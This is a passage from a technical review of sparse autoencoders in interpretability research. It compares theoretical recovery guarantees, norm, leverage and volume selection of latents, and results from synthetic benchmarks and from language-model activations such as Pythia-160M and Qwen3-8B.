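Sparsity is the most common restriction. Cui and colleagues show that reading along the true directions recovers the features in the limit where almost every input has at most one active feature. Their proof assumes that no two directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d nonzero directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, which is 1,536 for Pythia-160M. The result therefore cannot cover the tens of thousands of features a sparse autoencoder is meant to find.

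Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow many more features than dimensions and several active features per token. They prove that the true directions are identifiable, up to order, scale and the splitting of one feature into several, under four conditions:

- The number of active features per token stays bounded as the number of features n grows.
- Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is active.
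- Any two directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the tokens where one feature is active, the share on which any given second feature is also active is far below $1/\sqrt n$.

The last condition is strict, with a limit of 0.8% for n = 16,384. If features fire independently, each must be active on less than 0.8% of tokens, but the most frequent feature in SynthSAEBench is active on 40%. A hierarchy breaks the condition completely, because the general feature is active on every token where the specific one is.

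Chen and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm finds the features, which requires two more things of each one. Its frequency must be within a modest factor, polylogarithmic in n, of the most frequent feature's. And on enough of the tokens where it appears, its coefficient must reach some level h, when each token's coefficients have a total squared size of 1. Frequency and strength therefore enter separately, while energy multiplies them together. Strength matters through the number of latents, which must be at least about

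$$n\left(\frac1p\right)^{1/h^2},$$

where p is the share of tokens on which each latent is tuned to fire. With n = 16,384 and p = 1%, a token shared by three equally strong features gives $1/h^2=3$ and a requirement of 16 billion latents. A feature that dominates its tokens, with h near 1, needs 1.6 million. Their simulations succeed with at most 3n latents, which they attribute to interactions between latents that the proof ignores.

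In this theory, a latent's target frequency determines which features it can learn. A feature with frequency $f$ suits latents tuned to fire on a share of tokens between $f$ and roughly $\sqrt f$, so a feature active on 0.05% of tokens suits a target between 0.05% and about 2%. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the latents into groups with different targets, some of which suit rare features. A norm filter, by contrast, disfavors rare features that are also weak.

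In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask which features a dictionary recovers when it is too small for all of them. They assume that exactly K features are active on each input, that different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations, and that for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. The last condition rules out features that always appear together. In their illustration, someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks could use one word for both, but would then need an awkward correction to describe a tree without a sidewalk.

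Let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature i and let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the m most common. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible and

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m) ,$$

where C depends on how closely the learned direction must match. The frequencies in the tail are what limits recovery. If they fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with α > 1, then T(m) is proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, and the guarantee covers on the order of $m^{1-1/\alpha}$ features. For 65,536 latents, that is about 256 if α = 2 and about 40 if α = 1.5, up to a constant.

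The settings of SynthSAEBench show how demanding this is, although its features violate some of the assumptions. A dictionary of the 4,096 most frequent features omits an average of about 9 active features per sample. No frequency can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary of that size, even with C = 1. Frequencies range from 0.0005 to 0.4, so the theorem could cover the most frequent feature only if the dictionary omitted at most 800 of the 16,384 features, and the rarest only if it omitted at most one. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recover far more features than the theorem guarantees.

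The order in which features are recovered matters more than these numbers. A small dictionary favours common features, as selection by energy does, but adding latents until the tail is small corrects the dictionary's bias. A candidate pool works against this correction within each batch by reducing the number of available latents.

Peng and colleagues extend the result to hierarchies, where it guarantees only that some latent fires on nearly the same inputs as each feature. The directions are no longer unique. If a parent with activation $z_1$ is active whenever its child with activation $z_2$ is, then for any λ ≥ 0

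$$z_1a_1+z_2a_2=(z_1+\lambda z_2)\,a_1+z_2\,(a_2-\lambda a_1) .$$

Both sides give the same reconstruction with the same latents active on the same tokens, but the energies differ. Suppose the parent fires on 400 tokens and the child on 100 of those, always with activation 1, and the directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. With λ = 0 the energies are 400 and 100. With λ = 1, after rescaling the child's new direction to length one, they are 700 and 200. A norm filter would therefore rank the parent below a third latent with energy 500 when λ = 0 and above it when λ = 1.

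Nelson and colleagues aim for a weaker goal than finding true features, namely that two training runs should find the same ones. Their main condition concerns the directions that are active on any two observed tokens. For every combination z of those directions,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|zD\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

This means that two sparse codes for the same token differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ if both have an unsquared reconstruction error of at most ε under the same dictionary. With further assumptions about which latents fire together, Nelson and colleagues prove that separate runs find nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, and that the difference vanishes as ε goes to zero. Strict hierarchies violate these assumptions too. The assumptions require pairs of tokens that share a given latent and no other, but two tokens that share a child latent also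 share its parent.

The condition helps when a selector sets latents to zero, because the dropped part of a token's code is also sparse, so its energy is close to the loss it causes. The condition doesn't cover least-squares substitutes, which are dense.

Real autoencoders are some way from meeting the conditions under which the guarantee is useful. For a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' measurements imply that δ is at least 0.43, and the mean squared error was 0.166 for activation vectors of length one. With these values, the formula allows two codes to differ by about 1.08, which is more than the length of the activation vector.

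Nelson and colleagues also trained a variant with a more powerful encoder, which lowered the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M to 0.148, the lowest of the four designs they compared. Its dictionaries agreed least from run to run, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched directions. The design with the most stable dictionary reached 0.87 but had a higher error, 0.177. On synthetic data, the powerful encoder had been the most accurate and almost perfectly stable, so they attribute its instability on Pythia-160M to the difficulty of training it on real activations.

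## Experiments with known structure

Researchers who build their own data know the true features and can count how many a method recovers. With ordinary data matrices they can at least compare a selection with the best possible one. No experiment described here does both for norm, leverage and volume. The experiments that compare leverage and volume sampling contain no planted rare features, and most of those with planted rare features train autoencoders without using any of the three rules.

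### Leverage and volume sampling on data matrices

*Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression* (Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu, 2018) compares samplers on a prediction problem. Each data set is a table whose rows are n data points and whose columns are d input variables, and every point has a hidden response. The sampler picks k points, reveals their responses and fits a linear model to them. It therefore selects rows, which are like tokens, rather than columns, which are like latents. The paper reports the model's squared error over all n points, averaged over 100 runs, for seven data sets ranging from 252 points with 14 variables to 463,715 points with 90.

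Leverage sampling did badly with small samples, most clearly on an abalone data set with 4,177 points and 36 variables, where the error fell sharply once the sample passed a certain size. Independent draws repeat some directions before covering them all, which is also why the leverage bounds contain a logarithm. With 36 draws, leverage sampling misses even a point with a leverage of 1 about 36% of the time, whereas volume sampling always includes it.

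Ordinary volume sampling performed poorly with larger samples. When the sample size k exceeds d, it is equivalent to choosing d points by volume and the rest uniformly, regardless of leverage. Dereziński and colleagues constructed data on which its expected error can be at least 1.5 times the minimum even if the sample contains half of all points. Their leveraged volume sampling chooses the extra points by leverage instead. It matched or outperformed ordinary volume sampling and leverage sampling at every sample size they tried. They did not include norm sampling in the comparison.

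Belhadji and colleagues first tested column selection on matrices they built with only 20 columns, so that they could compute expected errors exactly by going through every set of three or five. When the singular values dropped sharply after the k-th, volume sampling on the full matrix came close to its worst case of k + 1 times the best rank-k error. Sampling on the top k right singular vectors did better, especially when few columns had nonzero rank-k leverage. With k = 3 and ten such columns, its bound is 2.2 times the best error, compared with 4 for volume sampling, and the measured errors were near the bound.

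They then drew 50 selections with each random method on four real data sets:

| Data set | Size | Rank-k leverage | Taking the top leverage scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (genes) | 62 × 2,000 | Nearly uniform | Very bad |
| Leukemia (genes) | 72 × 7,129 | Nearly uniform | Very bad |
| Basehock (text) | 1,993 × 4,862 | In few columns | Good |
| Relathe (text) | 1,427 × 4,322 | In few columns | Good |

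Pivoted QR, a greedy rule, showed the same pattern. A two-step method did best on both kinds of data. It draws about 10k columns at random, then picks k of them with a deterministic factorization. Sampling based on the top singular vectors was a close second.

Of these datasets, the text data most resemble a latent matrix, since each column records one word across many documents and many words are rare. But the good result on the text data is little evidence of how well a selector handles rare words. Belhadji and colleagues measured only the error, and if a few columns hold most of the leverage, a selector can reach a low error with those columns alone.

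Epperly's tests of adaptive randomized pivoting were mainly about speed. Processing proposals in blocks and finding the main directions from a randomly compressed matrix made the method more than ten times faster. The resulting version was among the fastest and most accurate ways to select rows. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to prefer norms when selecting latents once from a trained autoencoder.

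### The planted features of Sampled-SAE

Oozeer and colleagues planted 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, in four groups that combine high or low firing frequency with high or low strength. Each of the 10,000 samples is the sum of its active features plus noise with 1% of the signal's energy. Because frequency and strength vary separately, the experiment could show whether a norm pool removes rare features or only weak ones.

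The printed parameters contain mistakes. The text gives the frequent, strong features a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the frequent, weak ones, and omits the rare, weak group. In a table of measured strengths, both strong groups average about 0.80 and both weak groups 0.16, so the standard deviations must have been 1.0 and 0.2. The firing frequencies of 2% and 20% are also doubtful, because they imply about 105 active features per sample, but Oozeer and colleagues counted 61.5. If 2% is correct, the frequent features fire on about 11% of samples, and the rare, strong features have 4.7 times the energy of the frequent, weak ones, instead of 2.5 times.

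The signs of the planted strengths also cause a problem. Half of the strengths are negative because they come from a normal distribution around zero, but a latent's activation is never negative. An autoencoder therefore needs two latents with opposite directions for each feature.

BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, the most possible without fitting the noise, but this does not show that it found the features. Oozeer and colleagues say they used the same training parameters as for Pythia-160M. If those include the dictionary size of 65,536 latents, there were more than six latents for every sample.

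The Sampled-SAE versions did substantially worse. Oozeer and colleagues blame unstable training, which they were still investigating. Small pools may have contributed, since with K = 60 and ℓ = 1 each batch has only 60 decoder directions for a 256-dimensional space. They planned to count the features in each group that some latent matched with a cosine of at least 0.7, but they never reported those counts, so the only trial designed to test norm selection on rare features has no reported result on them.

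### SynthSAEBench with 4,096 latents

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark whose 16,384 features differ so much in energy, tests autoencoders and not selection rules. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. They compared five designs, with five random seeds at each of several sparsity levels. Two were BatchTopK and the older ReLU design with a penalty on activations. The other three were:

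- JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for firing.
- Matryoshka, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.
- Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time for each token, as ITDA picks its dictionary entries.

Matching pursuit is close to pivoted QR in spirit, but it chooses decoder directions afresh for every token.

The F1 score measured how well each latent detected the true feature that its direction matched best. F1 combines precision (the fraction of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the fraction of the feature's firings that the latent detects), and is 1 only if both are perfect. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activation vectors contain enough information to do better.

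Reconstruction quality did not predict these scores well. Matryoshka had the best detectors but reconstructed badly, while matching pursuit reconstructed best and had poor detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising the explained variance of most designs while slightly lowering F1. The previous section's argument that lower error need not mean better interpretability thus holds in practice, even on data that meet the autoencoder's basic assumption of one direction per feature.

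*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports how well different autoencoder designs recover the true directions in a slightly simplified version of the same data. Each score is the average cosine between learned directions and the true directions they were paired with. Matryoshka scored 0.756, JumpReLU 0.745, BatchTopK 0.725, matching pursuit 0.708 and the ReLU design 0.602. For comparison, the cosine between a true direction and its nearest true neighbour is about 0.15.

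With 4,096 latents, at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates 35 autoencoders of this width. It assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and miss the other 12,288, and includes a plot to support this. If so, this is the bias towards common features that Peng and colleagues' theory predicts for small dictionaries. The F1 of 0.88 does not reflect this loss because it is averaged over latents, which leaves out any feature that no latent matches.

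### Why rare features learn slowly

Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents, one for every true feature. If such a dictionary misses a rare feature, the cause is training rather than capacity. A shortage of examples can't be the cause either, because even the rarest feature fires about 100,000 times in 200 million samples.

Their explanation starts from the gradient. Suppose the latent activations Z are fixed and only the decoder is still learning. The gradient of half the mean squared error is

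$$\frac1N\,Z^\top Z\,(D-D^*) ,$$

where $D^*$ is the best decoder for those activations. The part of the decoder's error along the right singular vector $v_i$ therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to $\sigma_i^2/N$. For a latent that never fires with another, the rate is proportional to $E_j/N=p_js_j$, its energy per token. If it fires on one token in 2,000, the other 1,999 tokens teach its decoder direction nothing.

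Plain gradient descent thus favours high-energy directions, as norm sampling does. The remedy that Vafaii and colleagues propose is the natural gradient, which in this simplified setting multiplies the gradient by the inverse of $Z^\top Z/N$. Every direction then improves at the same rate, just as full leverage scores weight every direction equally. Implementations can add a damping term λ before inverting, and the rate becomes proportional to

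$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+N\lambda} ,$$

which is the weight that a ridge leverage score with penalty Nλ gives the same direction.

For latents that are either on or off, Vafaii and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent, the slowest direction takes at least $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ times as long to converge as the fastest. For SynthSAEBench, that ratio is 800. Most autoencoders train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps, and a simplified analysis of Adam lowers the bound to the square root of that ratio, about 28. These results assume fixed activations, but in real training the encoder changes too, and a latent with a poor direction may not fire when it should.

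They built the natural gradient into a model called BeFOND, which finds the active latents without an encoder, through repeated updates in which latents with overlapping directions suppress each other. The table gives their results with 16,384 latents. F1 is now an average over true features, so a missed feature lowers it. The rarest quarter contains 4,096 features.

| Design | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
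|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with penalty | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified (one run) | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified (one run) | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified (one run) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |

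(The first six rows are averages of three runs.)

Matching pursuit looked poor with 4,096 latents, but here it performs much better than the other standard designs. It also detects the rarest quarter of features better than it detects the average feature. Conclusions about a design drawn from a narrow dictionary may therefore not apply to rare features.

BeFOND differs from the other designs in several ways, so its lead is not all due to the natural gradient. Comparing versions of BeFOND is more informative. The version with natural gradients for both inference and learning reached an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates, while two versions with ordinary gradients for learning were still below that after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so other causes may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. In their timing, BeFOND took 12 to 14 times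 as long as BatchTopK.

The modified BatchTopK recipe is the most directly relevant to candidate pools. For the first 90% of training, it reserves a place in each batch for every latent's strongest positive activation, then fills the rest of the budget with the largest remaining values. A norm pool instead excludes the latents with the least energy. With 45 active latents per sample and 1,024 samples per batch, the reserved places take up at most 36% of the budget. F1 on the rarest quarter of features rose from 0.298 to 0.585. The recipe also changed the learning-rate schedule and raised the number of active latents from 35 to 45, so the reserved places may account for only part of the gain. It is still the best available evidence on how a batch-level rule affects rare features, and it is evidence against pools that exclude them.

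The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka recipes periodically restart inactive latents, pointing them at what the autoencoder currently fails to reconstruct. Adaptive sampling chooses new columns on the same principle.

### The three rules on one planted dictionary

No experiment has yet applied norm, leverage and volume selection to the same planted features and reported recovery by feature frequency. For perfect latents, whose activations equal those of the true features, the formulas from earlier sections already predict the outcome.

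Take the four groups of Oozeer and colleagues, with frequencies of 2% and 20%, standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0, and the group sizes they report (237, 265, 234 and 288, in the order of the table's columns). The planted strengths are positive as often as negative, so the columns of Z are nearly perpendicular and ridge leverage ranks them as norm does. If each rule selects 512 of the 1,024 features, it should keep about these shares of each group:

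| Rule | Frequent, strong | Rare, strong | Frequent, weak | Rare, weak | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 512 by norm or ridge leverage | 100% | 100% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 512 norm draws, with repeats | 85% | 17% | 7% | 1% | 25% |
| Volume sampling | 95% | 64% | 42% | 7% | 10% |
| Uniform, without repeats | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Selecting the 512 features with the largest norms loses the least energy but discards every rare, weak feature. It also keeps all the rare, strong features and nearly none of the frequent, weak ones, although Sampled-SAE was meant to do the opposite. Volume sampling keeps some features from every group, but uniform random sampling keeps seven times as many of the rare, weak ones.

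An experiment would be worth running because trained latents split, merge and miss features, and selection by leverage or volume should differ from selection by norm when latents overlap. SynthSAEBench alone would be a poor test of this, since its frequent features are also the strong ones and it has no near-copies. The planted dictionary should vary frequency and strength separately, as Oozeer and colleagues intended. It should also keep all strengths positive and include groups of features that nearly always fire together.

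The samples must also be numerous enough to measure a rare latent's energy. With 100,000 of them, a feature that fires on 0.05% appears about 50 times. For each band of frequency, the experiment should then report three numbers:

1. The share of features that still have a matching latent in the selection.
2. The share of each feature's energy that the selected latents can rebuild by least squares, which is what the theorems limit.
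3. The loss from setting the other latents to zero, which is what Sampled-SAE does.

BeFOND's dictionary would be a good starting point because it detects even the rarest quarter of features well, and Vafaii and colleagues have released their code and trained models. A standard BatchTopK dictionary would be missing many rare features before any selection began. A second version of the experiment should apply each rule during training, when the choice of pool also affects which latents learn.

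## Experiments on language-model activations

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers evaluate a dictionary on real activations indirectly, by its reconstruction error and by tests of its latents. The most direct evidence on selecting latents by norm comes from the Sampled-SAE experiments of Oozeer and colleagues. How norm and leverage would behave in practice also depends on what makes a latent's activations large and how redundant trained latents are, both of which other recent work measures.

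### Sampled-SAE on Pythia-160M

Oozeer and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, K = 60 and batches of 4,096 tokens. They report using the first 25 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, but they also list 50,000 training steps, which would use 205 million tokens at that batch size. Either they trained on the same text about eight times or one of the numbers is wrong.

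They evaluated the results with SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. One test, sparse probing, finds the few latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a language, then trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy with a single latent suggests that the latent matches the concept.

The norm pool in their main comparison has ℓ = 5, which means 300 latents per batch. It leaves 4.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.5% for BatchTopK. The probing results are mixed:

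| Latents in the classifier | Norm pool, ℓ = 5 | BatchTopK | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.676 | +0.068 |
| 2 | 0.761 | 0.762 | −0.001 |
| 5 | 0.851 | 0.802 | +0.049 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.876 | −0.020 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the norm pool, because Oozeer and colleagues tried twelve values of ℓ and chose the best ones by probing accuracy, while BatchTopK has no such setting.

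The rows labelled "Leverage" match the norm rows to every printed digit in both unexplained variance and accuracy, apparently because that score ranks latents exactly as the norm does. Oozeer and colleagues leave testing true leverage to future work.

Reconstruction is much worse with the other two scores. The uniform pool leaves 13.8% of the variance unexplained at ℓ = 4, and the entropy pool leaves 30.8% at ℓ = 3. With one latent, their probing accuracies are 0.688 and 0.682, about the same as BatchTopK's.

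Oozeer and colleagues report three other results:

- **Density.** Norm pools can give two to three times as many latents that fire on over 10% of tokens.
- **Absorption.** This is a failure in which a latent for a general concept stops firing wherever a latent for a more specific one does. Norm pools reduced it, according to plots without printed values. A small pool may do this mechanically, since fewer specific latents are available in each batch.
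- **Automated interpretability.** One language model describes a latent from examples, and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. BatchTopK scored 0.887. With ℓ = 100, the two norm scores reached 0.868 and 0.864, uniform 0.839 and entropy 0.821.

They conclude that no single value of ℓ is best on every measure, and they find no evidence that denser latents are easier to interpret.

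### How reliable the benchmark is

The audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* repeated SAEBench's tests five times on a fixed autoencoder for Gemma 2, changing only the evaluation's random seed. It uses the spread of the scores to derive the smallest difference between two single evaluations that is significant at the 95% level. This difference is 0.035 for probing with one latent, 0.012 for probing with five, and 0.016 for automated interpretability. The same formula gives about 0.02 for probing with two latents.

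By this standard, the norm pool's gains with one and five latents are real, and the result with two latents is a tie. BatchTopK leads the better norm score by 0.019 in automated interpretability, just above the threshold. The 0.004 difference between the two norm scores is well within the noise.

The thresholds account only for noise in the evaluation, not for variation between autoencoders trained from different seeds. The audit also trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. In probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each seed. Oozeer and colleagues trained each version from three seeds but do not report the spread of the probing accuracies, so the gain of 0.068 may partly reflect chance differences between seeds.

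In the same audit, shuffling the decoder directions so that every latent adds the wrong vector to the reconstruction barely changed probing accuracy with five latents (0.858 before, 0.857 after) and left automated interpretability at 0.790. Both scores depend only on when latents fire, so they don't measure the quality of the decoder directions. The score on RAVEL, a test that edits the model's activations through the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An autoencoder with random weights and the same sparsity still reached 0.744 in probing and 0.694 in automated interpretability, so the useful range of both scores is narrower than it looks.

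The audit did not examine absorption, one of the measures behind Sampled-SAE's advantage over BatchTopK. None of these tests measures how recovery varies with feature frequency. The standard probing tasks concern languages, professions and topics, which are common in web text, so a method could lose most of its rare features without any change in its scores.

### Latents that may never have trained

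The comparison between seeds is more informative about rare features. Oozeer and colleagues took each latent in one run, found the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any direction in another run, and averaged these values over all latents. The averages were 0.277 for BatchTopK, 0.179 for the norm pool and 0.157 for the uniform pool.

All three numbers are low. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine between one random direction and 65,536 others is about 0.154 on average. The uniform pool is therefore at chance level, and the norm pool is just above it. If latents shared by two runs matched with a cosine of 0.7 and all others were at chance, the averages would correspond to about 5% of latents being shared under the norm pool and 23% under BatchTopK.

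A likely reason is that most latents stayed close to their random starting directions. A latent outside the pool gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, and a pool of 300 leaves out 99.5% of the dictionary in each batch. If the same frequent latents are selected in batch after batch, the rest get little training except from the small auxiliary loss.

Oozeer and colleagues also found an average best cosine of about 0.72 between the Sampled-SAE and BatchTopK dictionaries, far higher than between two runs of the same method. This fits the same explanation if the Sampled-SAE and BatchTopK runs shared a seed, because untrained latents would then have nearly the same direction in both.

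BatchTopK itself seems undertrained here. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 12,288 latents on 500 million tokens of layer-9 activations from Pythia-160M. With about 64 active latents per token, matched directions in different runs had an average cosine of 0.73, even with one-to-one matching. The comparison is rough because the layer, width and amount of text all differ, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.277 is large.

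This also affects the claim of Oozeer and colleagues that their pools discover features BatchTopK lacks. As evidence, they list 20 latents whose best matches in the BatchTopK dictionary score below 0.15 on a similarity measure that averages the cosine of the directions with the similarity of the written explanations. But all 20 best matches are among the ten BatchTopK latents with the highest interpretability scores, so the search apparently covered only those ten instead of all 65,536. One of the 20 latents marks legal case citations and court districts, and its listed best match is a latent for a mixture of legal terms, hormones and sociodemographic factors. A full search might well have found a closer match.

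A norm pool during training may therefore harm rare features more than the error bounds suggest. The bounds apply to choosing which existing latents to keep. If a latent must enter the pool before it can learn, a rare feature may never get a latent. A counter in the training code would be enough to test this, by measuring how many latents ever enter a pool.

### Long activation vectors

A norm score is only as good as the activations it measures. Apart from biases, a standard encoder computes a pre-activation as

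$$\langle w_j,x\rangle=\|w_j\|\,\|x\|\cos(w_j,x),$$

where $w_j$ is the latent's encoder direction. Doubling the length of the activation vector x doubles the pre-activation, so it quadruples the token's contribution to the squared norm. Suppose some tokens have vectors three times as long as the others. A latent that fires on 1% of all tokens, all of them long, then gets more energy than an equally well-aligned latent that fires on 5% of all tokens, none of them long.

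Length would be a good signal if the language model used it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that most modern models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each sublayer reads it. They replaced the encoder's score with

$$e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(w_j,x)+b_j ,$$

with x measured from the decoder's offset. Training chooses the exponent a. At a = 1 the score is the usual inner product up to scale, and at a = 0 length has no effect. Starting from a = 0, training settled at 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none went above 0.5.

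The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and 65,536 latents. Explained variance was 0.77 for both kinds of score, and automated interpretability hardly changed. Probing accuracy with one latent, averaged over three training seeds, rose from 0.667 to 0.813. This increase is about four times the audit's threshold for a single evaluation, so it is unlikely to be noise.

Naihin and Stambler then looked for pairs of latents, one from each dictionary, with similar directions and similar activations. Of the 64,450 live latents in the standard dictionary, 8,661 had such a counterpart. The other 55,789 had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. They conclude that the standard score fills most of the dictionary with latents that detect vector length, and that these crowd out latents for content.

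One of their checks makes the second half of this less certain. They computed a trained dictionary's activations with the other score, without changing its weights. Probing accuracy then depended on the score used to compute the activations, while reconstruction still depended on the score used in training. If a standard dictionary probes well once its latents are rescored, it must already contain many of the directions it was thought not to have learned.

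Another reported result is hard to reconcile with the overall explained variance of 0.77. On the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions are reportedly 9.5 times as long as the inputs. The squared error on those tokens would then be at least 72 times the squared length of the inputs. Because those tokens account for at least a quarter of the total squared length, the overall explained variance would be far below zero. The two figures probably come from different samples of tokens.

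For selection by norm, the share of activations on long vectors matters most, and neither of these doubts affects it. The encoder already favors long vectors, and a norm filter would add a second bias toward them. Dividing each token's row of Z by the length of its activation vector before computing the norms removes this factor of length and takes little compute. This amounts to weighting the tokens, so the error bounds still hold for the weighted matrix. No one seems to have tried this weighting with a candidate pool.

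It is unclear how far the problem extends to Pythia-160M, the Sampled-SAE model. Cosine scoring gained only 3.4 percentage points on Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. On the larger Pythia-2.8B, it had an advantage at layer 8 but not by layer 24. Pythia models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling, and Naihin and Stambler suspect that this preserves some information about length. Even on Qwen3-8B, the standard score did better than cosine scoring on one of the eight probing tasks, sentiment.

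### Constant offsets and dead latents

Activations can also be large for a reason that has nothing to do with the individual token. Write μ for the average activation vector. A latent's pre-activation, before any bias, splits into two parts:

$$\langle w_j,x\rangle=\langle w_j,\mu\rangle+\langle w_j,x-\mu\rangle .$$

The first part is the same for every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) shows that it can determine, before training starts, whether a latent will ever fire. In some models, a few coordinates have a large, nearly constant value. A latent that points away from μ then has a negative pre-activation on every token and never fires, while one that points along μ fires on every token.

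They measure the severity by $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random encoder directions and 100,000 tokens, the share of latents that can never fire is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is negligible at γ = 1, about 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15. The TopK competition kills more, because the same well-aligned latents win on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second.

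With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting μ from every activation vector beforehand reduced the share of latents dead at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. Training can in principle learn the offset, but where γ was high, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

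The same split shows what a norm computed from raw pre-activations measures. Averaged over random encoder directions, the constant part accounts for

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

of the squared pre-activations. This is half at γ = 1 and 90% at γ = 3. Because raw norms also count negative values, a filter on them would then fill its pool with latents chosen by their alignment with the average vector, including many that never fire.

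The offset in the activations causes less trouble in language models. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. Sampled-SAE sets its decoder bias to the geometric median of the first batch, which would remove most of the offset if the encoder subtracts that bias. The paper's encoder formula does not subtract it, though the code may. Centering the activations is easy in any case, and a norm score should not be used without it.

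### How redundant real dictionaries are

Ridge leverage ranks latents differently from norm only if other latents can partly replace some of them. With no penalty and only two latents, whose columns have equal energy and a cosine of 0.5, each column accounts for a quarter of the other's energy. At a cosine of 0.95, it accounts for 90%. Leverage therefore adds little to the norm unless overlap is strong or involves many latents.

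Choi and colleagues counted near-duplicates, which are latents whose decoder directions are almost the same. The table gives their averages over three seeds for Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and about 32 active per token.

| Design | Near-duplicates | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 5 | 0.04% |
| BatchTopK | 108 | 0.9% |
| TopK | 121 | 1.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 1,369 | 11% |
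| Matching pursuit | 4,809 | 39% |

For BatchTopK, the share grew with dictionary width, from 0.4% at 3,072 latents to 0.9% at 12,288. It fell as the number of active latents per token increased, reaching 0.2% at 128. Exact or nearly exact copies therefore seem uncommon in the design that Sampled-SAE extends. Leverage and volume sampling improve most on norm when such copies are present.

The counts are of near-duplicate directions in D, however, and the corresponding columns of Z overlap only if the features fire on the same tokens. Matching pursuit should mostly prevent this. After picking a direction, it subtracts that direction's contribution, leaving a remainder perpendicular to the direction. A near-duplicate that has a cosine of 0.95 with the picked direction can then have a cosine of at most 0.31 with the remainder, so it will rarely be picked next. The 4,809 near-duplicates may therefore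 have nearly perpendicular columns in Z, in which case ridge leverage would rank them much as norm does.

In dictionaries trained with a penalty on activations, duplicates seem to fire together. Choi and colleagues propose a method that drops the encoder and solves for each token's activations directly under such a penalty. One version produced 3,191 near-duplicates on Pythia-160M. When they added a term that penalises similar directions only if both are active on the same input, the number fell to zero. The term could not have directly affected pairs that never fired together.

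Copies are also only one form of redundancy. A latent can be a combination of several others without resembling any of them, as in the hierarchy of animals, and counting similar pairs misses this. Computing ridge scores on Z for a trained dictionary and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking by norm would directly show how much the choice between the two rules matters.

### One feature split into many latents

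Some redundancy comes from features that need more than one dimension, which Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) study in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. In Mistral-7B, activations for the names of the months lie roughly on a ring, which a standard autoencoder can describe only with single directions.

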